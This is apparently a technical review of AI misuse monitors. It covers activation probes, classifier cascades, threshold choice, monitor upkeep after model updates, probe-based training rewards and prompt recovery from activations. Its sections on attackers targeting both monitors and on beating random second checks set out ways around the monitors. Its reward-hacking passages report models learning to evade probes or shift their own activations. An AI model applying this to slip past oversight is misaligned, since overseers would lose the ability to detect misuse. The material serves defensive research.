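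Training an attention probe on long texts also fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much. A larger model can still miss many long attacks. When the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Google's cheaper language model, as a classifier, it missed 55.41% of them.

The averaging probe's result is so bad that sampling error doesn't matter, but the selected probe's 3.03% miss rate is less certain. The published miss rates are consistent with a test set of about 231 long attacks, counted after the researchers removed prompts that overlapped with the training data. On that basis, the selected probe missed 7, and its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 6%. The test therefore doesn't show whether the probe is better than Flash at finding long attacks.

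Kramár and colleagues may also have made linear probes look worse than they are, because they tuned their training setup for larger probes. On a separate collection of tasks with Gemma 2, their linear probe had a median AUC of about 81%, while a simple linear classifier from earlier work reached about 94–95%. Better training would probably help on short texts, but averaging would still dilute a short passage in a long text.

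Replacing the averaging linear probe with the best design lowered the weighted error by almost 4 percentage points. Training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the version that did best on the validation data typically lowered it by only 0.3 points. The differences among the best designs were not statistically significant.

Flash had the lowest weighted error in the tests, at 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe and 6.18% for the averaging probe. However, applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives higher totals, about 4.2% for the selected probe, so it is safer to rely on the separate rates. The selected probe missed fewer of the published jailbreaks than Flash (2.41% compared with 8.74%) but more of the attacks spread over several turns (26.25% compared with 13.51%).

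### Rewritten attacks

The selected probe missed about twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Flash did, which is the most worrying part of the results. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cite work arguing that reducing it is extremely hard, if not impossible. A developer should therefore not count on a better probe design to stop someone who keeps trying.

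The linear probe with a moving average missed only 14.15% of the rewritten attacks, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. It probably caught more attacks mainly because it flagged most conversations about security. Comparing two monitors' miss rates is fair only if they have similar false positive rates on relevant text.

A miss rate for one attempt also understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. After an automated search for better instructions, the researchers' attacking model got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer in 26% of single attempts, up from 20%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 78% of the time. In practice, the gain would be smaller because some requests are harder than others.

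An attack that gets past a monitor can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions in normal use, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker might find a third that reduces accuracy less. An assessor should therefore measure how useful the answers are, as well as how many attacks the monitor misses.

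### Rare attacks and the choice of threshold

In the earlier invented example, one request in 1,000 was an attack, but attacks could easily be rarer. If only 100 of 1,000,000 short prompts were attacks, the selected probe's false positive rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 false flags. The probe would catch about 91 of the attacks if they were worded plainly, so roughly one flag in 78 would be correct. If the attackers had rewritten their requests as stories, it would catch only about 58.

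Reviewing 7,000 prompts at two minutes each would take more than 230 hours, and blocking them automatically would annoy many customers. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the flags to be correct when the attacks are plain.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues also report results for an earlier weighting, in which missed attacks had a weight of 1 rather than 5. The table applies both sets of results to the same million prompts.

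| Monitor | Harmless prompts flagged | Plain attacks caught, out of 100 | Rewritten attacks caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | about 7,000 | 91 | 58 |
| Same design, missed attacks given less weight | about 2,100 | 83 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 2,500 | 91 | 79 |

The stricter threshold removes about 70% of the false alarms and misses only 8 more of the plain attacks, but it also misses 28 more of the rewritten ones. A developer who tests only plain attacks could easily conclude that the stricter threshold barely reduces detection.

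The right threshold also depends on who uses the service. Flash would raise fewer false alarms than the selected probe on ordinary traffic, but it could raise more on a service for security professionals, because its false positive rate on harmless security questions was 14.09%, compared with 6.71% for the probe.

Anthropic describes a similar choice for Claude Fable 5's classifiers, which block a security request unless it looks clearly safe. It calls this caution a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It kept the margin wide for Fable 5.1 because of that model's greater cyber skills, and acknowledges that the classifiers will still block some harmless work. Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

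Whatever threshold the developer chooses, it will need rechecking, since changes in the model, its users or even the hardware can shift the scores.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade uses a cheap probe for most requests and a more expensive classifier for the rest. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe has two thresholds. If they were −2 and +3, a prompt scoring −4 would pass, one scoring +5 would raise an alarm, and one scoring +1 would go to a language model for a decision. The cost per prompt is roughly

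cost = cost of the probe + share sent on × cost of the language model

In the Gemini tests, a cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent on to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, so a developer would need to measure it on its own traffic. They also compared thresholds using the test data, and many of the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less well established than the cost saving.

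The larger language model cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. An attack that scores below the lower threshold passes without a second check. Lowering that threshold sends some of these attacks to the language model, but it also sends more harmless prompts there.

A developer could control costs by sending only a random selection of borderline prompts to a second check. Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this randomness by repeating a request. If half of the borderline prompts skipped the second check, an attacker who sent the same prompt ten times would have a 99.9% chance of avoiding it at least once. The researchers' lowest-error cascade uses fixed thresholds rather than random selection.

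### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham and colleagues first tested their Claude Sonnet 4 probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used only exchanges from people whose attempts were not in the training data, and shortened each exchange to at most 20,000 tokens. To compare miss rates, they set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT.

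The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than a small external classifier and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked best. The 1.4% isn't comparable to Google's 42.46%, because the subjects were different and the attackers in Anthropic's dataset were not responding to this probe.

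The researchers then built a cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the alarm threshold is 0 and the probe gives a disguised attack a score of +4. If the attacker gets the classifier's score down to −3, the final score is 2.2 − 1.35 = +0.85, and the system still stops the answer. The attacker would have to lower the classifier's score below about −4.9 to get through without changing the probe's score.

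Most of the savings come from replacing the first-stage language model with a probe. In an earlier cascade, the first stage was a language model that read all traffic and cost about a third as much to run as the second stage. It passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the earlier cascade cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. In the new system, the first stage is a probe that costs almost nothing to run and passes on 5.5% of traffic. The total falls to about 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's cost.

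Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems. They call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
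| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest system uses far less compute, but the improvement in security is less certain because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the newest system were as weak as the oldest, attackers would find about four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests, and the systems guarded different models.

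The refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals per million requests. It includes attacks that the system correctly stopped, so it isn't a false positive rate, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of these attacks there were. The rate is slightly higher than those of the two previous systems but lower than the oldest system's.

### Why independent errors help

Two monitors are much more useful together if they miss different attacks. If each misses a share m of attacks, the share that gets past both is

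both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 10%, both monitors would miss 1% of attacks if their misses were independent (r = 0), 5.5% if r were 0.5, and the full 10% if they always missed the same ones. In the last case, the second monitor would add nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their classifiers ranked the attack exchanges by suspiciousness. The probe's ranking differed more from the Haiku classifier's than the rankings of two external classifiers differed from each other. The researchers conclude that a probe and an external classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. This is plausible because the probe uses what the guarded model has already computed from the text, while an external classifier processes the text separately.

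Monitors whose rankings are less correlated can still miss many of the same attacks, so it would be more useful to know how many attacks both missed than how correlated their rankings are. In the Gemini tests, about 9% of rewritten attacks would get past both the selected probe and Flash if their misses were independent. If Flash missed only attacks that the probe also missed, the figure would be 20.65%. Kramár and colleagues do not report the actual figure.

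### Attackers who target both monitors

The measured independence applies to a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker who knows the system has two monitors will look for inputs that get past both, and these may not be hard to find even if they are rare in the collection. The collection may also exaggerate the independence. If its attackers were targeting systems that used only external classifiers, they would have concentrated on weaknesses those classifiers share and had no reason to look for weaknesses in a probe.

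The number of attempts an attacker needs also depends on what the service reveals. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of attempts independently. An attacker who learns only whether the system blocked a request needs about 400 attempts on average to get past both. An attacker who can see which monitor flagged the request might first find wording that gets past one, in about 20 attempts, and then vary the rest of the request until it gets past the other, in about 20 more. This works only if the second set of changes does not undo the first, but in the best case it reduces the total from about 400 attempts to about 40.

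The paid attack on Anthropic's final system is the closest to a real test. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and had to beat the probe and classifier together. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and nobody found a single method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is fairly good evidence that the combination resists attacks by motivated people who see only the model's responses.

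The live test is weaker evidence about attackers with more time, better tools or access to scores. Paid participants also failed to find a method that worked on every question against the earlier cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme later found such methods with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also didn't run the same live test with the probe removed, so they can't say how much of the final system's resistance comes from independent errors.

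A developer can at least give the same refusal after the same delay, whichever monitor triggered it, to avoid making the attacker's work easier. Applying the delay to all traffic would also slow down some harmless answers.

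## Keeping an activation monitor reliable after deployment

Developers fit a probe's weights and threshold to one version of a model, the way it is run, and the kind of traffic it receives. After launch, engineers may move the model to other hardware, compress it or train it further, and customers may use it for new tasks. If developers don't update the probe, its error rates can rise without any visible fault.

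### Rounding differences

Computers round the result of each calculation, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. A service processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change that order, so the same prompt may produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times. Rounding also depends on the number format. Both bfloat16 and float16 use 16 bits per number, but bfloat16 keeps fewer digits to cover a wider range. The 32-bit format, float32, keeps many more digits than either.

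*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much this matters for three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise either positive film reviews or spam text messages, then ran them with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in the three formats. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically moved an activation by 0.5–1.3% of its length. In float16, the change was about an eighth as large.

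Changes of this size affect whether a text is flagged only when its score is near the threshold. In the two-number example, the break-in request had the activation (6, 4) and a score of +1. Moving that activation by 1% of its length can change the score by at most 0.16, so the request stays flagged, but a text that scored +0.1 could lose its flag.

| Token the probe read | Verdicts that differed between two runs | When both runs had the same text | When the texts differed |
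|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.08% | – |
| 5th token of the answer | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

On prompts, about one verdict in 1,300 changed, and no probe's accuracy moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. Verdicts on answers changed more often, mainly because the answers changed. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer then changes too. In bfloat16, changing the batch size made 25% of answers differ by the 20th token. For a misuse monitor, some of the changed verdicts would be correct, since one version of an answer may be more harmful than the other.

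Most of these changes don't show up in average accuracy, because verdicts that become correct offset verdicts that become wrong. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts differed, but accuracy differed by only 0.31 points. A developer should therefore run the same texts under both settings and compare the verdicts one by one. In float32, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts, so it is a good format for audits that someone else has to reproduce.

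One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely because the model's activations exceeded the format's maximum of 65,504 and became invalid values from the middle layer onwards. In most programming languages, checking whether an invalid value is above a threshold returns "no", so a carelessly written monitor would never raise an alarm. The model's answers would also break, which should alert the developer, but it is safer to treat every invalid score as an alarm.

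These results are reassuring for monitors that read prompts, with some reservations. Khatri could not isolate the effect of the hardware, because the two larger models ran on a different graphics processor in float32. Commercial services may also use batches much larger than 16. Khatri expects safety probes, which apply strict thresholds to harder texts, to be more sensitive than the probes tested here.

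### Why a good ranking can give a poor alarm

Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUC, which covers every possible threshold, but a deployed monitor uses only one. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 100 harmless tasks, of which 90 score below 4, five score 8 and five score 9. Ten harmful tasks all score 5. If each harmful task is paired with each harmless one, the harmful task scores higher in 90% of pairs, so the AUC is 90%.

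| Alarm if the score is above | Harmless tasks flagged, out of 100 | Harmful tasks caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |

This monitor's AUC is fixed, but its usefulness depends on how many false alarms the developer can tolerate. It is useless if the limit is 5% of harmless tasks, but it catches every harmful task if the limit is 10%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar problem with monitors for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and chat. In one test, an attacker had planted an instruction in the text that a tool returned to an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, and a probe had to predict whether the agent would obey it. The probe reached an AUC of 92.2%, but at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. At a threshold chosen for 10%,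 it caught four.

The contrast arises partly because Gao calculated the 92.2% AUC over single attempts, whereas each case groups ten attempts at the same task. When Gao grouped the attempts for the AUC too, the study's main probe scored 80.3%. It is still a poor alarm, because it caught only two of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold.

Grouping matters because an agent gives the monitor many opportunities to raise a false alarm during one task. If each check has a false positive rate p and the checks are independent, then

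chance of a false alarm in n checks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 22.6% for five checks, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Checks within one task usually resemble each other, so the true figure lies between 5% and these values. A developer whose staff review whole tasks should count false alarms per task.

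Gao's thresholds also did not transfer well to new tasks. A threshold intended to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. If the new cases had come from the same mix as those used to set the threshold, the probability of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. The overall rate can also be low while the rate in one part of the service is high. With a threshold intended to flag at most 5% of harmless cases, a comparison monitor that read only text flagged 2.7% overall, but 14% of those involving the workplace chat program Slack.

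Setting a threshold requires a minimum number of harmless examples. If a developer collects m independent harmless tasks and sets the threshold at their highest score, the chance that more than 5% of future harmless tasks will exceed it is at most 0.95ᵐ. That chance is below 5% with 59 tasks, but could be as high as 31% with 23, the number Gao had in another test. Gao therefore set no threshold for that test and reported no detection rate. By the same calculation, a developer who wants a false positive rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000 harmless tasks. The calculation holds only while new tasks resemble the old ones, and it does not show that the monitor will catch anything.

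Probes improved alarms in two of Gao's four tests. Adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection of high-stakes requests from 37.8% to 64.2% at the 5% threshold. In the test of predicting refusals, it raised detection from 61.3% to 71.9%. Activations did not help in the test with planted instructions, but that test used one small model and fewer harmful cases than Gao had planned.

### When the model is updated

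Further training can move a concept's direction in activation space. In the two-number example, the probe has weights (−1, 2) and bias −1, and the attack direction is (1, 1). Suppose an update moves the attack direction to (1, 0) and leaves the security direction at (2, 1).

| Text | New activation | Old probe | Retrained probe, with weights (1, −2) and bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a past breach | (6, 3) | −1 | −1 |
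| Request for help with a break-in | (6, 2) | −3 | +1 |

The old probe now gives the harmful request the lower score. The activations still distinguish the two texts, though, and a retrained probe separates them as well as before.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether linear probes for four properties still work after a model is updated. The probes read six layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan left them unchanged while updating the models in up to twelve ways, for a total of 2,520 comparisons. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Others used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. QLoRA applies LoRA to a model that is already quantized.

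| Update | Probes whose AUC fell by at least 5 points | Probes whose AUC fell below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

How often probes degraded also depended on the property they detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 5 points, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for refusals. At a strict threshold, detection could fall by more than the AUC did. The typical probe for harmful requests lost 2.4 points of AUC, but the share of harmful texts it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

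In most cases, the updates seem to have moved the signal rather than erased it. Duan retrained 42 of the degraded probes on the updated models, and the typical one recovered 98% of its lost AUC. There was also a cheaper repair that needed no labelled examples. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that converts new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then reads the converted activation. For a linear probe this adds no running cost, because

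w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x

so the developer can calculate the new weights, Aᵀw, once.

The repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it, but by a lenient standard. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 70%. The probes for personal information and harmful requests returned almost to their original AUC. Duan did not test whether attackers could evade the repaired probes more easily. Both models are small, so the same percentages may not hold for larger models.

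A developer should retest its probes after any fine-tuning, even when the update's purpose is unrelated to safety. A quicker check is enough after quantization. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage. Its predictions can help a developer decide which probes to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

### Probe scores as training rewards

Developers can also use a probe's score to train the model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers and adjusts the model to increase the reward. If the reward is for a low hallucination score, the model can learn to make fewer false claims, or it can learn to change its activations or wording so that false claims get low scores. In the second case, the score improves but the answers don't, and the probe no longer measures hallucination as it did before.

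In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B with rewards of this kind. Two probes found factual claims in the model's answers and estimated whether each was false. When they flagged a claim, the model could keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the model learned from those scores.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that misled the probes, but the evidence suggests that it mostly learned the intended behaviour. False claims fell by 58% when the researchers also picked the best of 32 retractions or corrections for each flagged claim. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer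 false claims initially. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

The reward probes remained informative after training. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among possible corrections, and the choices were equally good whether the probes ran on the original model or the trained one. This comparison used a single training run and tested only how the probes ranked corrections. All the scores could have risen together without changing the ranking, and more bad corrections would then pass a fixed threshold.

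After training, the probes that flagged claims were correct in 85–88% of their flags and caught 56–61% of false claims. The researchers had measured an AUC of 94% before training, but under easier conditions, so these figures don't show whether training weakened the probes. The reward did not include these probes' scores, so the model had little direct incentive to evade them. Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might still teach a model to evade its reward probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini made consistently.

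A probe can fail when training makes a model's answers longer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies models that learn to collect rewards without doing the task. In early experiments, probes that averaged all tokens or read only the last one were easy to evade as answers grew longer during training. The researchers switched to an attention-based design that Kramár and colleagues had developed for Gemini.

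A developer that trains a model on one probe's score should monitor the model with a second probe kept out of that training. The second probe won't be fully independent, because Yocam and colleagues found overlap between separately trained probes, so people should also label a sample of the trained model's answers. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that some models can influence their own activations enough to weaken simple monitors.

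### Activation Consistency Training

Training can also use activations to make the model itself harder to manipulate. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) uses pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean prompt and a manipulated version of it. For jailbreaks, the pair is a plain harmful request and a disguised version of the same request. For prompt injection, it is an ordinary task and the same task with an attacker's instruction planted in the material the model has to read.

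The two prompts end in the same few tokens, typically about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. Training keeps the activations at these tokens constant across the pair. It minimises

loss = sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖new model's activation on the manipulated prompt − original model's activation on the clean prompt‖²

A disguised harmful request should then lead to the same refusal as a plain one, and a planted instruction should have no effect. The researchers also apply the same loss to ordinary prompts, each paired with itself, to limit the damage to normal use.

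They tested five models that reason before answering. For each defended model, they trained a separate attacking model. A jailbreak counted as a success if any of 40 attempts at a harmful request worked, and an injection counted if any of eight attempts did. The table gives success rates before and after the training. The last column gives MMLU scores for the models trained against jailbreaks.

| Model | Jailbreaks | Injected instructions | General knowledge |
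|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% → 14% | 100% → 63% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 0% | 96% → 59% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% → 0% | 91% → 50% | 75.9% → 70.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% → 1% | 100% → 37% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% → 33% | 100% → at least 96% | 69.6% → 66.9% |

The defence worked much better against jailbreaks than against injected instructions, which it hardly protected Gemma from. It lowered general-knowledge scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points. An alternative that trains the model's written output lowered them by no more than 2.4 points, but jailbreaks still succeeded 15–57% of the time in four of the five models.

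Usefulness under attack mostly improved. Phi-4-reasoning completed the user's task without obeying the planted instruction in 47.2% of cases, up from 2.8%. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 44% to 68%, while GPT-OSS-20B did not change. Without an attack, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a set of classification tasks fell from 88.8% to 72.1% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 80.0% to 68.3%. The other three models lost less than 3 points. Shah and colleagues warn that attackers with direct access to a model's weights might still succeed.

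They did not test how the training affects activation monitors. It might help a misuse probe, because a disguised request would look more like a plain one, which is easier to catch. But it could weaken a probe that detects planted instructions from the final tokens, since the training removes the difference the probe relies on. The method also uses LoRA, which damaged many of Duan's probes. A developer who adopts this defence should retest every monitor, as after any other fine-tuning.

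### A maintenance schedule

The developer should set limits for missed attacks and false alarms before each retest, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. The developer can't measure the miss rate from live traffic, because nobody sees the attacks that the monitor misses. Measuring it requires a private set of labelled attacks that the developer refreshes regularly.

The sets also have to be large enough. Suppose the limit is a 15% miss rate. If the monitor misses 24 of 200 attacks, its measured miss rate is 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. If it misses 72 of 600, the measured rate is still 12%, but the highest plausible true rate is just below 15%.

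Taking a monitor out of service should not leave the model unmonitored. The developer can send all traffic to a separate language-model classifier or return to the previous version of the model until the monitor works again. The test schedule below is a reasonable starting point, but a riskier service would need more frequent tests.

| When | What to retest | Result that takes the monitor out of service |
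|---|---|---|
| Every day | The share of traffic flagged, invalid scores, and verdicts on a fixed set of attacks and harmless texts | Repeated invalid scores, or more changed verdicts than rounding caused at launch |
| After a change of hardware, number format or batch size | Verdicts on the same texts before and after, with prompts and answers counted separately | Missed attacks or false alarms above the limit |
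| After quantization | Both error rates at the threshold in use | Either rate above its limit |
| Before releasing a fine-tuned model, including one trained for consistency | The full launch tests, including long texts and rewritten attacks | Either rate still above its limit after repair or retraining |
| During and after training on a probe's score | Human labels on a sample of new answers, and a probe kept out of the training | The score improves but the labelled answers don't |
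| When the service gains new tools, tasks or customers | False alarms per task, for each group of users, on new harmless tasks | A rate above the limit in any large group, or too few tasks to set a threshold |
| Every three months | A new attack by people or models that adapt to the current monitor | More successful attacks than the limit allows |

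## Measuring what exposed activations and explanations reveal

Developers who retrain probes and compare model versions often store activations. These usually determine the prompt, even though they can look safer to store than prompts because they are only numbers. Researchers have recovered text from activations, sometimes word for word. Explanations of a model's decisions can also reveal private data and help someone copy the model.

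### Why different prompts have different activations

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that it gives every prompt a different activation at its last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one. Exceptions exist, but they have probability zero.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, and its activation is w for one prompt and w² for another. The two activations are equal only if w is 0 or 1. If the developer draws w at random from all the numbers between 0 and 2, the chance of drawing exactly 0 or 1 is zero.

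The proof extends this idea to billions of weights. The squared distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, which is a kind of smooth function. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues describe one setting of the weights that gives them different activations, so the distance can't be zero for all weights. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so the set of weights that give at least one pair the same activations also has no volume.

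Nikolaou and colleagues show that training also has zero probability of leading the weights to an exception, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it. They assume random starting weights, a finite number of training steps of limited size, and smooth calculations in the model. Someone could still build an exception deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same vector.

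The theorem applies to exact numbers, but computers round. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than activation values once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share a last-token activation. Nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, though, and ordinary ones could still all have different activations.

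Tests suggest that different prompts produce different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no two prompts with the same last-token activation in any model they tested. They counted two activations as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar activations and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none matched.

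### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Every prompt has its own activation, but an attacker still has to find which prompt produced a particular activation. The search becomes manageable if the attacker has the model's weights and the activation at every position of one layer. Each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the attacker can search for one token at a time, from left to right.

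Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". The activations below are invented.

| Position | Observed activation | Expected if the token is a | If it is b | If it is c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.0) | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.5) |
| 2, after a | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.2) |

At position 1, only a matches, so the attacker needs to consider only prompts that begin with a. At position 2, only b matches. This takes at most six comparisons, whereas checking every two-token prompt would take nine. For a 10-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, working token by token takes at most 1.28 million comparisons, whereas checking every possible prompt would take about 10^51.

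Recovery is certain even with noise, as long as the noise moves each activation by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. At position 2, the closest candidates are b and c, which are 0.76 apart, so noise of length below 0.38 can't change the answer. Larger noise may cause errors.

Nikolaou and colleagues exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts they tested on GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Ten were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on guessing plausible English. They also recovered 50 10-token prompts from each of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both quantized to 4 bits. Quantization gives little or no protection against an attacker who runs the same quantized model.

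The last token's activation alone still determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues give no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. A store that holds only that activation is harder to exploit today, but a developer shouldn't treat it as anonymous, because someone may find a better method.

### How much text researchers have recovered

Two studies examine services that split a model between several machines, each of which passes its activations to the next: *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) and *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) focuses on the last layer of GPT-2. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues,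 2025) uses only token probabilities.

| Study | What the attacker had | Text | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Weights, and every position's activation at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B | One medical prompt of 4,112 tokens | 86.9% of tokens (F1), not exact |
| Dong and colleagues | No weights, but activations for the attacker's own prompts as well as the victim's | Prompts of about 1,000 tokens | 81.6% (F1) |
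| Qu and colleagues | Weights, and every position's activation after 60 layers of Llama-65B | 150 airline reviews | 88.4% of tokens, in the right place |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Weights, and every position's activation at GPT-2's last layer | 200 prompts of 10 tokens | 97.5% of prompts exactly |
| Nazir and colleagues | Token probabilities from Llama 2 Chat, and a model trained to turn them into prompts | Coding prompts | 60.5% of prompts exactly |

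F1 combines the share of the prompt's tokens that the attacker recovered with the share of the recovered tokens that were correct. Roughly one token in eight was wrong or missing for the 4,112-token prompt, so Dong and colleagues are generous in calling it "nearly perfectly" recovered. Typical errors were stray fragments of other languages and close substitutes, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". A reader could still follow most of a patient's story, but might get some facts wrong. The same method exactly recovered at least half of the longest coding prompts from Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model.

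Dong and colleagues recovered less from deep layers. They exactly recovered 53% of short prompts to Llama 2 from layer 2, but only 4% from layer 32, the last. Słowikowski and Majewski's 97.5% also comes from a last layer, though in a smaller model. Since the theorem applies at the last layer, the 4% figure probably reflects a weak attack more than lost information.

Attacks are improving quickly. On airline reviews, Qu and colleagues' method got 88.4% of tokens right, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method they tried. Their method recovered 66% of names and other key nouns in full, which is a better measure of harm than the token rate because many tokens are easy-to-guess words like "the".

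### Private weights and short prompts

Evidence is mixed on whether private fine-tuning protects a model's activations. Qu and colleagues recovered 85.4% of tokens when the attacker knew the original model but not the fine-tuned weights of the earlier layers. When Dong and colleagues tried to imitate a fine-tuned Llama 3 from its activations and then recover prompts, their best F1 was only 43%.

Training a separate model to translate activations into text, using about 9,500 of the attacker's own general prompts, gave better results. This method worked well on mental health conversations but produced almost nothing meaningful on coding prompts to an 8-billion-parameter model. Keeping the weights private therefore seems to help mainly with text unlike anything the attacker can collect.

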